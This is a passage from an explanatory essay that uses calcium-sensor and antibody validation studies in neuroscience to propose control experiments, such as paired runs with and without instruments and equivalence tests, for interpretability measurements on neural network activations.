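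How often tags mislead also depends on what counts as an error. GL2 tagged with EYFP would pass a test of location but fail a test of amount. Viking, one of the fly proteins that failed the replacement test, still gave Sarov and colleagues an informative pattern. A useful estimate would need to specify the property being tested and sample proteins at random. To measure a true rate of 10% to within 3 percentage points, researchers would need to check about 400 proteins, including many that have no antibody yet.

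## Calcium sensors that changed brain activity

Neuroscientists use calcium sensors to follow many neurons at once. When a neuron fires, it produces an electrical pulse called a spike, and calcium flows into the cell. The sensor is a protein that brightens when it binds calcium, so it shows roughly when the neuron fired. Because the sensor works by binding calcium, it always affects the calcium in the cell, whereas a tag on MreB or a Clp protease may or may not disturb the protein.

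GCaMP is a widely used family of calcium sensors. Researchers give mice the sensor's gene by breeding or with a virus, and the mice then make the sensor themselves. *Deciphering the molecular mechanism responsible for GCaMP6m's Ca2+-dependent change in fluorescence* describes the sensor's three parts. The middle part is a green fluorescent protein (GFP) with an opening in its side, next to the part that glows. On one side of the opening is most of calmodulin, a protein that binds calcium, and on the other is M13, a short peptide that calmodulin can bind. According to *Calcium imaging for analgesic drug discovery*, when up to four calcium ions bind to calmodulin, it changes shape and binds M13. This alters the chemistry around the glowing part, and the GFP brightens.

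### Why a calcium sensor is also a buffer

Cells have many molecules, called buffers, that pick up calcium and release it again. Eisner, Neher and colleagues (2023) estimate in *Physiology of intracellular calcium buffering* that only about 1% of a resting cell's calcium is free. A sensor competes with these buffers for calcium, so it is a buffer too, as McMahon and Jackson (2018) stress in *An Inconvenient Truth*.

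Rose, Goltstein and colleagues (2014), in *Putting a finishing touch on GECIs*, give formulas for the size of the effect. Let κ be the number of ions that a buffer takes up for each extra ion that stays free. Then

rise in free calcium = calcium entering / (1 + κ_cell + κ_sensor),

where κ_cell covers the cell's own buffers. For the sensor,

κ_sensor = K × S / (K + c)²,

where S is the sensor's concentration, c is the free calcium at rest, and K is the calcium concentration at which half the sensor has bound calcium. The time calcium takes to return to its resting level grows in proportion to 1 + κ_cell + κ_sensor.

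Rose and colleagues also list concentrations that others measured for GCaMP3, an older version. The last two columns of this table come from the formulas with K = 660 nM, c = 50 nM and κ_cell = 50, a plausible value for an excitatory neuron.

| Source of the sensor | Concentration | κ_sensor | Calcium rise, compared with no sensor | Return time, compared with no sensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bred into the mouse | 5.4 µM | 7 | 88% | 1.1 times |
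| Virus, after 4 weeks | 72 µM | 94 | 35% | 2.8 times |
| Virus, after 7 weeks | 130 µM | 170 | 23% | 4.3 times |

These figures are rough, because the formula treats each sensor molecule as if it bound a single ion.

Using less sensor reduces the buffering but also dims the signal. Rose and colleagues show that, under ideal conditions, the signal-to-noise ratio is proportional to √κ_sensor / (1 + κ_cell + κ_sensor). This ratio is greatest when κ_sensor = 1 + κ_cell, so the sensor concentration that gives the clearest signal also halves the rise in free calcium.

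A neuroscientist who knew both values of κ could correct the measured calcium rise, but these values are hard to measure in a living neuron. The correction also wouldn't account for any lasting change in how the neuron fires.

### Large events in the cortex

Steinmetz, Buetfering and colleagues (2017), in *Aberrant Cortical Activity in Multiple GCaMP6-Expressing Transgenic Mouse Lines*, found altered brain activity in mice bred to make GCaMP6f, a fast version of the calcium sensor GCaMP6. In these mice, a cell makes the sensor only if it also makes two other foreign proteins, Cre and tTA. Cre cuts out a stop sequence in front of the sensor's gene, and tTA switches the gene on. In the worst-affected genotype, excitatory neurons throughout the cortex made all three proteins.

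Electrodes in the cortex picked up abnormal events in all four recorded mice of this genotype and in none of ten mice from five other lines. Of those ten, four made a calcium sensor from a different combination of genes, two made a light-sensitive protein instead, and four were wild-type, with no added genes.

The events came roughly every 2 to 10 seconds, were larger than 1 millivolt, lasted more than 10 milliseconds and spread over more than a millimetre. A single neuron's spike is smaller than 0.75 millivolts, lasts less than 2 milliseconds and fades within a tenth of a millimetre, so many neurons must have been active together. Steinmetz and colleagues call the events epileptiform because they resemble the brief discharges that occur between seizures in epilepsy.

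Under a microscope, the events appeared as flashes that raised fluorescence by more than 10%. A flash alone could have come from movement, a fault in the optics or a rise in calcium without any neurons firing. An electrode measures voltage and doesn't depend on fluorescence, so it could show that the brain's electrical activity had changed. Steinmetz and colleagues recorded the voltage and the flashes at different times, and matched the two by frequency, minimum interval, relative size and location in the cortex.

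Electrodes also work in mice that have no sensor. Without the wild-type recordings, the events could have been real but normal for a mouse.

Recording a neuron with an electrode and a calcium sensor at the same time shows how accurately the sensor reports spikes. Huang, Ledochowitsch and colleagues (2021), in *Relationship between simultaneously recorded spiking activity and fluorescence signal*, did this for 48 neurons in mice that made the sensor GCaMP6. With the microscope zoomed in on one neuron and the analysis tuned to its known spikes, they detected between 40% and 80% of isolated spikes, depending on the mouse line, at a false alarm rate of 1%. When they reduced the image quality to imitate a view of hundreds of neurons, this fell to between 16% and 43%. The missed spikes are an instrument contribution, since the neuron did fire. But because the recorded neurons all contained the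 sensor, this method can't show whether the sensor changed how they fired.

### More cells and an earlier start

Steinmetz and colleagues then looked for the flashes in images from 175 mice in four laboratories and found them in 63. One of the best clues to the cause came from mice that had inherited an unintended genetic change. Cre sometimes cuts out the stop sequence in a parent's egg or sperm cells, so the offspring lack it in every cell. They then make the sensor wherever tTA is active, instead of only in the intended neurons.

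In a mouse line meant to make the sensor in only one layer of the cortex, all four mice with this accident had events, compared with none of the 11 without it. In a second line, five of eight mice with the accident had events, compared with none of three without it. The mice being compared had the same genetic background and the same levels of Cre and tTA. They differed mainly in how many neurons made the sensor, and perhaps in how much each neuron made.

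The researchers then delayed production of the sensor with doxycycline, a drug that blocks tTA and so keeps mice from making the sensor. They gave it to 14 mice of a high-risk genotype from birth to seven weeks of age. Within three to four weeks after the drug was stopped, sensor levels matched those in untreated mice. None of the 14 had events in the imaged area, although the researchers followed 11 of them for more than 30 weeks. Among five untreated mice, three had events by 13 weeks and two had none up to 23 weeks.

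The experiment suggests that the sensor caused harm during brain development. An adult brain with the usual amount of sensor could be free of events, so calcium buffering during recording was not enough to cause them.

The doxycycline experiment doesn't show that the treated mice were healthy. The microscope covered only a small window over the part of the cortex that handles touch, and two of the treated mice had seizures. Doxycycline would also have prevented any other harm that active tTA does to a young brain. The breeding accident is better evidence on whether tTA was the cause, because tTA was the same in both groups.

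Steinmetz and colleagues say the cause is still unknown. They think broad production of GCaMP, particularly during development, is probably a major factor, but Cre and tTA can both be toxic, and some strains of mice are more prone to seizures. Most of the 27 mice without Cre made a sensor, but none had events, so Cre may well contribute. They couldn't say which cell types or periods of development matter, or whether some versions of GCaMP are worse than others.

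Even if the sensor changed the activity, it may not have done so by buffering calcium. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2018) found in *Improved calcium sensor GCaMP-X overcomes the calcium channel perturbations* that the sensor's calmodulin also interferes with the channels that let calcium into the cell.

### A sham injection

The bred mice produced Cre and tTA along with the sensor. In *Expression of GCaMP6s in the dentate gyrus induces tonic–clonic seizures*, Teng, Wang and colleagues (2024) avoided both proteins by using a virus to deliver the gene for GCaMP6s, a slower version of the sensor, to wild-type adult mice. They injected the virus into the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus that filters incoming signals, and recorded brain waves through screws in the skull for 12 weeks.

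The injection exposes a mouse to surgery, a needle wound, a virus and a large amount of foreign protein, any of which might cause seizures. Teng and colleagues therefore injected other mice with the same type and volume of virus, carrying the gene for plain GFP instead. These mice served as a sham control, exposed to all of these possible causes but not to the parts of GCaMP that bind calcium and respond to it.

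| Injected gene | Mice | Seizures recorded |
|---|---|---|
| GCaMP6s | 4 | Many, mostly in weeks 6 to 8 |
| GCaMP6s, virus diluted 1:50 | 4 | One, in week 7 |
| GCaMP6f | 4 | One, in week 2 |
| GFP | 4 | None |

One of the GCaMP6s mice died after the seventh week, and the survivors stopped having seizures after the eighth. A researcher who tested for side effects only in the first month, or only after ten weeks, could have concluded that the sensor was safe.

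Teng and colleagues also found that, in brain slices from the seventh week, neurons with GCaMP6s fired more spikes than neurons with GFP in response to the same current. By the tenth week the difference was much smaller, which fits the timing of the seizures.

The groups are small, and the researchers didn't assign mice to them at random or hide the assignments from the people who checked the recordings. Each recording lasted one or two days, so the researchers could have missed seizures between recordings. Even if GFP caused seizures in a third of mice, there would be about a 20% chance of seeing none in a group of four.

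Teng and colleagues conclude that inflammation and tissue damage from the injection didn't contribute to the seizures. The sham control supports only the claim that the injection wasn't enough by itself to cause them. In a related experiment, they implanted an optical fibre above the injection site, and seizures began two to four weeks after surgery. They suspect that the extra injury made the seizures start earlier. If so, damage does matter when the sensor is present.

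The results for GCaMP6f are also hard to explain by buffering alone. Using the K values that Rose and colleagues list (144 nM for GCaMP6s and 375 nM for GCaMP6f), GCaMP6s buffers calcium only about 1.8 times as strongly as GCaMP6f at the same concentration. Teng and colleagues suggest that GCaMP6f releases calcium too quickly to disturb the cell, but Steinmetz and colleagues' worst-affected mice made GCaMP6f. Teng and colleagues injected their mice at eight weeks or older, so waiting until adulthood doesn't protect every part of the brain, although it seemed to protect the cortex.

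### Waves that electrodes did not find

Other parts of the hippocampus responded differently. *Aberrant hippocampal Ca2+ microwaves following synapsin-dependent adeno-associated viral expression of Ca2+ indicators* (Masala, Mittag et al., 2024) reports patches of bright calcium signal, 200 to 300 micrometres across, that moved through the tissue at 5 to 25 micrometres a second. With one common virus, none of four wild-type mice had these waves two weeks after the injection, but all four had them by four to six weeks.

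The researchers first noticed the waves in mice with a mutation that causes epilepsy. Wild-type mice with the same sensor had similar waves, which ruled out the disease as the cause. If the researchers had compared the epileptic mice only with wild-type mice that had no sensor, they could have mistaken the waves for a symptom of epilepsy.

Four in five mice had waves at the original virus concentration, and three in seven did at half that concentration. The first group had also had the sensor for eight weeks and the second for six, so the difference could be due to dose, time or both. An analysis of 28 injections linked both dose and time to the waves. Five mice in which a different method put the sensor in fewer cells had no waves.

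Masala and colleagues also recorded with electrodes, but found no electrical pattern that matched the waves. They couldn't image at the same time, so it's possible that no wave passed near the electrode. It remains unclear whether the neurons were firing or calcium was leaking from stores inside the cells. This could be settled with electrodes for the cortical events because those events were frequent and covered a large area.

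### Why affected mice could seem normal

Neuroscientists had good reasons to trust data from the mice that Steinmetz and colleagues studied. Mice with events learned and performed tasks about as well as mice without them. Their responses to images were also similar to those of wild-type mice when the researchers excluded periods with events. Researchers saw seizures in only 13 of 91 mice with high-risk genotypes, though nobody monitored the mice continuously.

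The events were also easy to miss because they often didn't reach the visual cortex, which many laboratories study. Researchers at one institute detected events in five of seven mice when they imaged a whole hemisphere, compared with four of 11 when they imaged a smaller area.

Normal task performance did not rule out distortion by the sensor, because performance and average responses can stay much the same while other measurements change a lot. Suppose activity in two brain regions is uncorrelated and has a variance of 1 in each. Then add an event of size 10 to both regions in the same 2% of time bins. Average activity rises by only 0.2, but the events add a shared variance of 100 × 0.02 × 0.98 = 1.96, which raises the correlation between the regions from 0 to 1.96 / 2.96, or 0.66. A researcher would report a strong connection that the sensor had created. Steinmetz and colleagues warn that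 such events dominate measurements of correlation and variability in affected mice.

Excluding visibly ill animals may not solve the problem. Huang and colleagues excluded mice with seizures, but spike patterns still often differed between the GCaMP6s and GCaMP6f lines. They suspect that one or more of the added genes affected the neurons. They recorded no neurons without a sensor, so their data can't show which line, if either, was normal.

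## Controls for activation measurements, matched to those of biology

Researchers who study activations can usually run the same network on the same text without the instrument, which gives them the comparison that Huang and colleagues lacked. Most of the other controls from the biology cases also have counterparts.

| Control in biology | Counterpart for activations | Distortion it can detect |
|---|---|---|
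| Untagged cells | A run on the same text without the instrument | A change that the instrument causes in the network |
| Sham injection or expression, such as plain GFP | Identity insertion | Side effects of the code that inserts things |
| Sham injection or expression, such as plain GFP | A probe or direction built from permuted labels | A score that needs no information about the property |
| Moved or swapped tag | Another layer, type of probe or framing text | A result that depends on one choice of instrument |
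| Different doses of the label | Different sizes of intervention | A distortion that grows with the dose |
| Replacing the natural protein with the tagged one | Task loss with the instrument in place | Damage to the network's performance |
| A method that needs no tag | A behavioural or causal test | A readable property that the network doesn't use |

### Where the match fails

Comparison with an untouched system works better for networks than for cells. A biologist can't remove the tag from a cell and observe that cell again over the same period, so the comparison has to use other, untagged cells, which may differ in other ways, such as how much of the protein they make. A frozen network starts every run in the same state, so each text can serve as its own control. Framing text is an exception, because removing it changes the input, but a researcher can still compare activations on the task's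 tokens, which appear in both runs.

The sham injection has two counterparts for neural networks. An identity insertion tests for a perturbation, as Teng and colleagues' GFP injections did. A permuted-label probe measures the instrument's contribution but doesn't detect perturbation. Suppose fine-tuning raises a probe's accuracy from 80% to 95% on a balanced set of questions and statements. A linear probe fitted to shuffled labels would score about 50% on new sentences both before and after fine-tuning, so this control would not reveal that the network had changed.

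The spread of a permuted-label control matters as well as its average. Noël's permuted-label and random-direction controls differed more in spread than in average. If a probe scores 0.19 and its control averages 0.15, the probe is four standard deviations above the control's average when the standard deviation is 0.01, but only one when it is 0.04.

Swapping the instrument is also harder to interpret in a network. A protein has one natural arrangement in a given cell, so two good tags should show the same arrangement. Two layers have different activations, so a probe can succeed on one and fail on the other without either result being wrong. Changing the framing text is closer to changing a tag, since all the framings are supposed to measure the same thing.

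A probe that reads a copy of the activations has no dose to vary. Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* on probing, part of an online framework for judging claims about neural networks, therefore lists dose-response tests as not applicable to ordinary probes. Researchers who steer or patch a model can try several strengths, but the distortion may not grow steadily with strength. A hidden unit that is inactive at half strength could become active at full strength, so a harmless small dose is weak evidence that a large one is harmless.

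Of the biological controls, independent methods have the loosest match in activation measurements. Electron cryotomography could show MreB without a tag, but every method for studying activations starts from the same numbers, which a correct hook copies exactly. Claims about what those numbers mean, or what the network does with them, are what need independent support.

Barez and colleagues describe one way to get it, called amnesic probing. The researcher removes the part of an activation h that lies along the probe's direction w:

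h̃ = h − ((h · w) / ‖w‖²) w.

For the invented question probe, with w = (0.8, −0.5, 1.0), the activation (2.0, 0.4, 0.5) becomes about (1.20, 0.90, −0.51). The weighted sum is now zero, so the probe's score is its constant b, −0.6, as it would be for any other text after the same removal. If the model then gets worse at answering questions, the removed information probably contributed to its answers. If nothing changes, the model may still use the property through another copy elsewhere. The removal can also miss some of the information or damage other concepts. Because amnesic probing alters activations, it needs controls of its own, such as removing a random direction.

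### Comparing runs with and without the instrument

To check whether an instrument perturbs a network, researchers can use a paired-run test:

1. Run the model on a fixed set of texts with the instrument off and then on. Keep the batch size, number format and software the same, unless the instrument requires a change, in which case the change counts as part of the instrument. The texts must be fixed because if the model writes its own, one different token can change everything after it.
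2. Compare the outputs, and then the activations at each layer. Layers before the instrument should match, and a difference there means that something else has changed. For later layers, a convenient measure is ‖h′ − h‖ / ‖h‖, where h is the activation without the instrument and h′ the one with it.
3. Run the model without the instrument several more times, varying whatever will vary during the study, such as which texts share a batch. The differences between these runs are the noise floor.
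4. Decide how large a distortion the study's claim could survive. This is the tolerance, and it should depend on the size of the claimed effect.
5. Calculate how much the instrument changes the quantity that the study will report, and test whether the change is within the tolerance.

Reading later activations requires a hook in both runs, so the comparison run has one too. The researcher can first test this hook alone by comparing the model's outputs with and without it, since reading outputs doesn't require a hook. This test won't catch a hook that leaves the outputs correct but saves the wrong numbers, so the saved values need a separate check.

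The noise floor is sometimes exactly zero, because the same code on the same machine can give identical results. When it is zero, any difference comes from the instrument or the changes it requires. If the noise floor is larger than the tolerance, the researcher must average over more texts or use a more stable set-up.

Researchers should fix the tolerance before seeing the results, or they may choose one that the results happen to meet. Similarly, Bugaud's *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks* would require researchers to register their predictions before generating the test data.

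Here is an example with invented numbers. Researchers want to alter one feature of an SAE at layer 10 and measure the effect on a question probe at layer 20. They use pairs of sentences such as "Is it raining?" and "It is raining", and measure the gap between the probe's scores for the two sentences in each pair. They expect altering the feature to shrink the gap by 0.40. Inserting the SAE might change the gap by itself, so they set a tolerance of a tenth of the expected effect, or 0.04 in either direction. In repeated runs without the SAE, the gap changes by zero on average, with a standard deviation of 0.02.

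The table shows how inserting the unaltered SAE changes the gap in two versions of the check.

| | Larger check | Smaller check |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs | 100 | 10 |
| Average change in the gap | 0.010 | 0.030 |
| Standard deviation of the change | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| p for a difference from zero | 0.048 | 0.37 |
| 90% confidence interval | 0.002 to 0.018 | −0.028 to 0.088 |
| Within the tolerance? | Yes | Not established |

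The change in the larger check is statistically significant, but its whole confidence interval is within ±0.04, so the SAE passes. In the smaller check, the distortion could plausibly be as large as 0.088, or 22% of the expected effect, even though the change is not significant. With the same spread, about 70 pairs would narrow that interval to roughly 0.02 on either side of the average.

The check should use an equivalence test, which starts from the assumption that the distortion is too large and requires enough data to reject it. A non-significant result from an ordinary significance test is not enough, because that test starts from the assumption that there is no difference. Researchers can rarely reject that assumption with little data, so the check would become easier to pass as the number of texts shrank. Checking whether a 90% interval fits inside the tolerance is the same as running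 two tests with a 5% error rate each, one against a change above 0.04 and one against a change below −0.04.

Changes in opposite directions can cancel out in an average. In the larger check, if the changes follow a bell curve, the gap moved by more than 0.04 in about 43% of pairs, whereas noise alone would move it that much in about 5%. The SAE is acceptable for claims about the average gap but not about particular sentences.

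Using the same sentence pairs with and without the SAE makes such a small change measurable. The larger check estimates the average change with a standard error of 0.05 / √100 = 0.005. Suppose the gap itself varies between pairs with a standard deviation of 1. If the researchers had to use different sentences with and without the SAE, as biologists must use different cells, the standard error with n pairs in each group would be √(2/n). Reaching 0.005 would take 80,000 pairs in each group.

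### The controls each kind of study needs

The minimum set of controls depends on whether the instrument only reads the activations or also changes something.

| Kind of study | Minimum controls | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reading only | Outputs with and without the recording code; a random-label probe; a classifier that sees only the text; an untrained network, if the claim is about training | A few hundred extra runs and some refitted probes, plus a full pass through the untrained network |
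| Labelling by prompt | The controls for reading; several framing texts on each side; permuted-label directions | One set of runs for each framing text |
| Replacing activations | Identity insertion; a random change of matched size; distance from natural activations; the paired-run test on the claimed quantity | One or more extra runs per text for each control |
| Updating weights | The original network, with the same data and probe; the same training from random initial weights; a fresh probe on the changed network | At least one more training run, and storage for the original weights |

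The recording code should be checked first, because the check takes minutes on a small model and a failure would undermine everything that follows. Mechanistic Validity's *Dependency Order* gives a similar rule for causal experiments. Its example is a patching score of 0.48 that is reported as evidence of a causal relationship, although random vectors score 0.44.

In a study that only reads activations, most of the other controls take little compute because the researcher can refit probes on saved activations. Skipping the refitting to save more compute can lead to more false alarms. Braun compared two ways of estimating how much a probe's result could vary by chance. In simulations, resampling the test items while keeping the same fitted probe gave false alarms up to 9% of the time, while shuffling the labels and refitting the probe each time gave them 2% of the time.

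Noël's 36 pairs of framing texts would need only 12 sets of runs per model, because each direction is the difference between two averages, which can be reused across pairs. Permuted-label directions need no new runs if the researcher has saved the activation for each task. Noël recommends reporting the score from every prompt, pairing each framing on one side with each on the other, and scoring a meaningless direction by the same rules as the real one.

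Saved files are less useful in studies that replace activations, because each replacement changes what the later layers compute. One random change could be unusually harmful or harmless, so the researcher needs several. Twenty random changes on 1,000 texts take 20,000 runs, although each run can start from the layer where the replacement happens. Measuring the loss with the instrument in place takes almost no computation beyond these runs, and this loss is more informative than the percentage of loss recovered.

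Controlling for weight updates takes the most compute. Repeating the training from random initial weights roughly doubles the compute a study needs, and using three random seeds for both versions would take six training runs instead of one. Keeping the original weights requires only disk space, about 14 gigabytes for a model with 7 billion weights in a 16-bit format. Fitting a fresh probe requires little more than labelled activations.

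### Antibody validation as a precedent

Biologists have tried to agree on a shared set of controls for one of their instruments, the antibody. An antibody is supposed to bind one protein, but many also bind others or fail to bind their target. *Antibody characterization is critical to enhance reproducibility in biomedical research* (Kahn, Virk and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that about half of commercial antibodies fail to meet basic standards.

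A 2010 standard set out how to report information about an antibody but didn't recommend experiments to test the antibody. To fill this gap, *A proposal for validation of antibodies* (Uhlen, Bandrowski and colleagues, 2016) recommended five approaches, called pillars. The table gives each approach, a weakness that Kahn and colleagues list, and the nearest counterpart for a probe.

| Approach | Weakness | Nearest counterpart for a probe |
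|---|---|---|
| Remove or reduce the target protein by altering its gene's activity, and see whether the signal falls | Needs cells that researchers can alter genetically | A network known to lack the property |
| Compare with a method that uses no antibody | Needs samples with different amounts of the protein, and can miss binding to similar proteins | A behavioural test |
| Compare with another antibody to the same protein | Needs to be known where each antibody binds | A probe fitted to different examples or framings |
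| Make cells produce extra target protein | Can make an antibody seem more specific than it is | Texts or models in which researchers have planted the property |
| Identify the proteins that the antibody pulls out of a sample | May confuse the target with proteins attached to it | An inspection of what else raises the probe's score |

Gene removal is the hardest biological control to reproduce in a neural network. Biologists can delete the gene for one protein and leave nearly all the others intact, but nobody can delete one concept from a trained network so cleanly. An untrained network lacks any concept that training would have taught it, but it also lacks everything else it would have learned.

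Biologists use fusion tags and antibodies to check each other. Uhlen and colleagues' fourth approach to validating antibodies was originally called the expression of tagged proteins. The two methods can agree and both be wrong, as when antibody images seemed to confirm the MreB helices.

Researchers need only use as many of the five approaches as they can, and the right ones depend on how they will use the antibody. *Enhanced validation of antibodies for research applications* reports that more than 6,000 antibodies passed at least one of the five for Western blots, which separate a sample's proteins by size before the antibody binds.

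How much evidence one passed validation test provides depends on the approach. Ayoubi, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling of an antibody validation procedure enables quantification of antibody performance*, tested 614 commercial antibodies against 65 proteins. For immunofluorescence, they imaged normal cells and cells without the target gene together, so that a good antibody would light up only the normal ones. They then compared their results with the evidence behind each manufacturer's recommendation.

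| Manufacturer's evidence | Confirmed for Western blots | Confirmed for immunofluorescence |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with a method that uses no antibody | 80% | 38% |
| Removing or reducing the target protein | 89% | 80% (16 of 20) |

For Western blots, the two kinds of evidence were almost equally reliable, but for immunofluorescence the difference was large. The genetic approach had an advantage in this comparison because Ayoubi and colleagues' own test was also genetic, and an antibody that had passed one genetic test was likely to pass another. Even so, 38% is a poor result for antibodies that manufacturers had recommended for immunofluorescence.

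Manufacturers had relied on the genetic approach for only 7% of their immunofluorescence recommendations, and on comparisons with other methods for 83%. Cost is a likely reason. Ayoubi and colleagues estimate that a test with knockout cells costs about $25,000, while most antibodies bring in less than $5,000 in total sales. If a standard lets people choose among controls, they will tend to choose the cheapest one.

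*Improving the integrity and reproducibility of research that uses antibodies* points out that the proposed standard also doesn't specify how many samples a comparison with another method needs, or whether researchers must calculate a correlation. A paired-run test would have the same weakness if its users didn't have to report the number of texts, the noise floor, the tolerance and the confidence interval. Antibodypedia's *Enhanced validation* turns the five approaches into separate requirements for each use and asks for the primary data, usually images.

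### Validity checklists for interpretability

Several groups proposed standards for interpretability in 2025 and 2026. Barez and colleagues would judge every method on five dimensions:

- whether the components it marks as important have a large effect when researchers alter them;
- how much of the behaviour it accounts for;
- whether its results survive changes that shouldn't matter, such as a new random seed or a paraphrase;
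- whether the components are necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour;
- whether the explanation helps people predict or fix the model.

Uhlen and colleagues let researchers choose among approaches. Barez and colleagues instead ask for results on all five dimensions, but they vary the emphasis by method. For probes, this includes looking for confounding factors shared by the examples used to fit the probe, and for steering it includes checking for side effects.

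They also give six standards for studies that use probes. Researchers should report control tasks, prefer simple probes, test whether the network uses the property, show all layers instead of just the best one, separate claims about what is readable from claims about what the network uses, and repeat the study with other seeds and data splits. These standards deal well with the probe's contribution. But none requires a run without the recording code, so a study could meet all six even if its hook had altered the network.

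Mechanistic Validity also has five headings, which cover whether the concept is well defined, the causal evidence is sound, the result generalises, the instrument is reliable, and the conclusion fits the evidence. It holds that a claim is only as strong as its weakest dimension. Its *Design Principles* reject a single overall score because two claims with the same total can have quite different gaps in their evidence. By its criteria, a linear probe alone leaves a claim merely "proposed". A causal experiment can raise the claim to "causally suggestive", and adding control tasks and agreement between methods can make it "mechanistically supported".

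The two checklists differ on how to interpret a failed probe. Mechanistic Validity's case study treats a failed probe as evidence against a representation and a successful one as ambiguous. Barez and colleagues' list of inappropriate uses of probing includes concluding from a low score that a property is absent. Theirs is the better argument, because a linear probe can miss a property that a larger probe would find.

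Another proposal, from *Position* (2026), is for papers to include a section stating the assumptions under which an experiment would support a causal claim. For example, a patching method that trains its own directions can score highly because the training found a spurious match, so its users must assume that this didn't happen. *Position* examined ten papers in detail and 30 more from their abstracts and metadata, and found no such sections. Abstracts are weak evidence of whether a paper has such a section, and *Position* presents the first ten papers as evidence of a gap, not an estimate of how common it is.

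One objection is that authors can avoid this requirement by describing their results without causal words. If a paper says only that a property is readable from an activation, the requirement doesn't apply, though readers may still infer that the network uses that property. Another possible objection is that the proposal imposes one theory of causation on the field. *Position* replies that it only asks authors to state what their own experiments already assume.

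Checklists can also encourage people to tick boxes without doing the work well. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) tries to prevent this with a system that examines the code and data along with the written report. The system gives each group of checks to a separate AI agent, and its developers tried it on 30 pieces of interpretability research by people and AI systems. Running the code can expose a result that doesn't reproduce, but a faulty hook will usually give the same wrong numbers each time. The system would need to run the model without the hook to find the fault.

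Some researchers want clearer criteria for a valid explanation before a list of tests. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) requires a valid explanation to be about the network itself, refer to real things inside it, trace a causal chain and make testable predictions. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2025) gives formal axioms instead. An explanation based on a feature that exists only because of the probe would fail the requirement to refer to real things, but a researcher would still need a control to discover that the probe had created the feature.

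Resource demands and arbitrary thresholds are harder problems. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that testing all five dimensions may take too many resources for large studies, and that cut-offs for success may have no theoretical basis. The paired-run test's cut-off of a tenth of the claimed effect is also a convention, and a researcher could defend a twentieth or a fifth. But because the cut-off is a fraction of the claimed effect, readers can at least see how much of that effect the instrument could explain.

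Passing a control also rules out only the error that the control tests for. *Guidelines for authors and reviewers on antibody use in physiology studies* gives the example of an absorption control, which can show that an antibody binds its target but can't show that it binds nothing else. A control can itself be too noisy to trust, as Braun's placebo correction was, and this would not be apparent from a checklist that recorded only whether a study used a placebo.

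Open testing may do more than a checklist to improve the instruments. After Ayoubi and colleagues shared their results, manufacturers reassessed more than half of the antibodies that had performed poorly, and changed the recommended uses of many or stopped selling them. Interpretability also has shared tests, such as SAEBench for sparse autoencoders and RAVEL for methods that locate concepts in a network. These tests can show what a method is capable of, but they can't check another researcher's code. Similarly, Kahn and colleagues say that characterisation establishes which uses an antibody suits, but that each laboratory must still validate the batch it receives.
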